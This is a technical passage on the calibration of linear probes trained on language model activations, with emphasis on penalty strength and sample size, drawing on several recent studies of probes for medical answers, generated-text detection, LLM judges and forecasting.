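A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text. Researchers use probes to check, for example, whether the activations indicate that a statement is false. The activations are the probe's features, and training the probe doesn't change the language model, so the features are fixed, as the linear theory requires. There are usually thousands of features, and labelled examples can be scarce.

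Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained penalised logistic probes to recognise correct answers to medical questions. Their 800 training examples consisted of one correct and one wrong answer to each of 400 questions. They used activations from four language models, with between 2,304 and 4,096 dimensions, so κ is between about 2.9 and 5.1. The training data are therefore separable unless some examples have linearly dependent activations.

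The average calibration error was 34%, and Platt scaling reduced it to 13.5%. Each measurement used 100 test examples in ten bins. If the predictions were spread evenly over the bins, even perfectly calibrated ones would have a measured error of about 10%, so the 13.5% may be mostly noise. The 34% is much too large to be explained this way.

A penalty that is too weak could explain much of the overconfidence. In the usual software convention, their setting corresponds to μ = 1/800. For equally informative features of variance 1 and γ² = 5, the penalty κ/γ² that matches the true weights would be at least 450 times as strong. This is only a rough comparison, because real activations are far from equally informative. The change in writing style may also contribute, since 12 of the 16 measurements tested probes on a style they weren't trained on.

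Other probes are much better calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports calibration errors of at most 1% for two probes on four kinds of text. This is consistent with the theory, because a probe that almost never makes a mistake is nearly calibrated even when its predictions are extreme.

Calibration also depends on the choice of classifier. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained on 600 examples predicted whether a language model's answer was correct. Linear probes were the best calibrated, and small neural networks trained on the same activations had substantially higher calibration errors in every subject area. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses squared error instead of the logistic loss to train linear probes on models that grade other models' answers. On tasks with objectively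 correct answers, these probes were better calibrated than every alternative tested, for all six models. Squared error penalises outputs above 1 or below 0, so the weights don't grow without bound when the data are separable.

A probe can also be better calibrated than the confidence that a language model states in words. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two on 3,020 answers to forecasting questions. Both were almost equally good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but the probe's calibration error was 4.4%, compared with 9.3% for the stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were correct only 70% of the time.

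These probes differ in task, penalty, loss and accuracy, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of κ. A direct test would keep the language model and the task fixed, vary only the number of labelled examples, and measure calibration on a large test set written in the same style.
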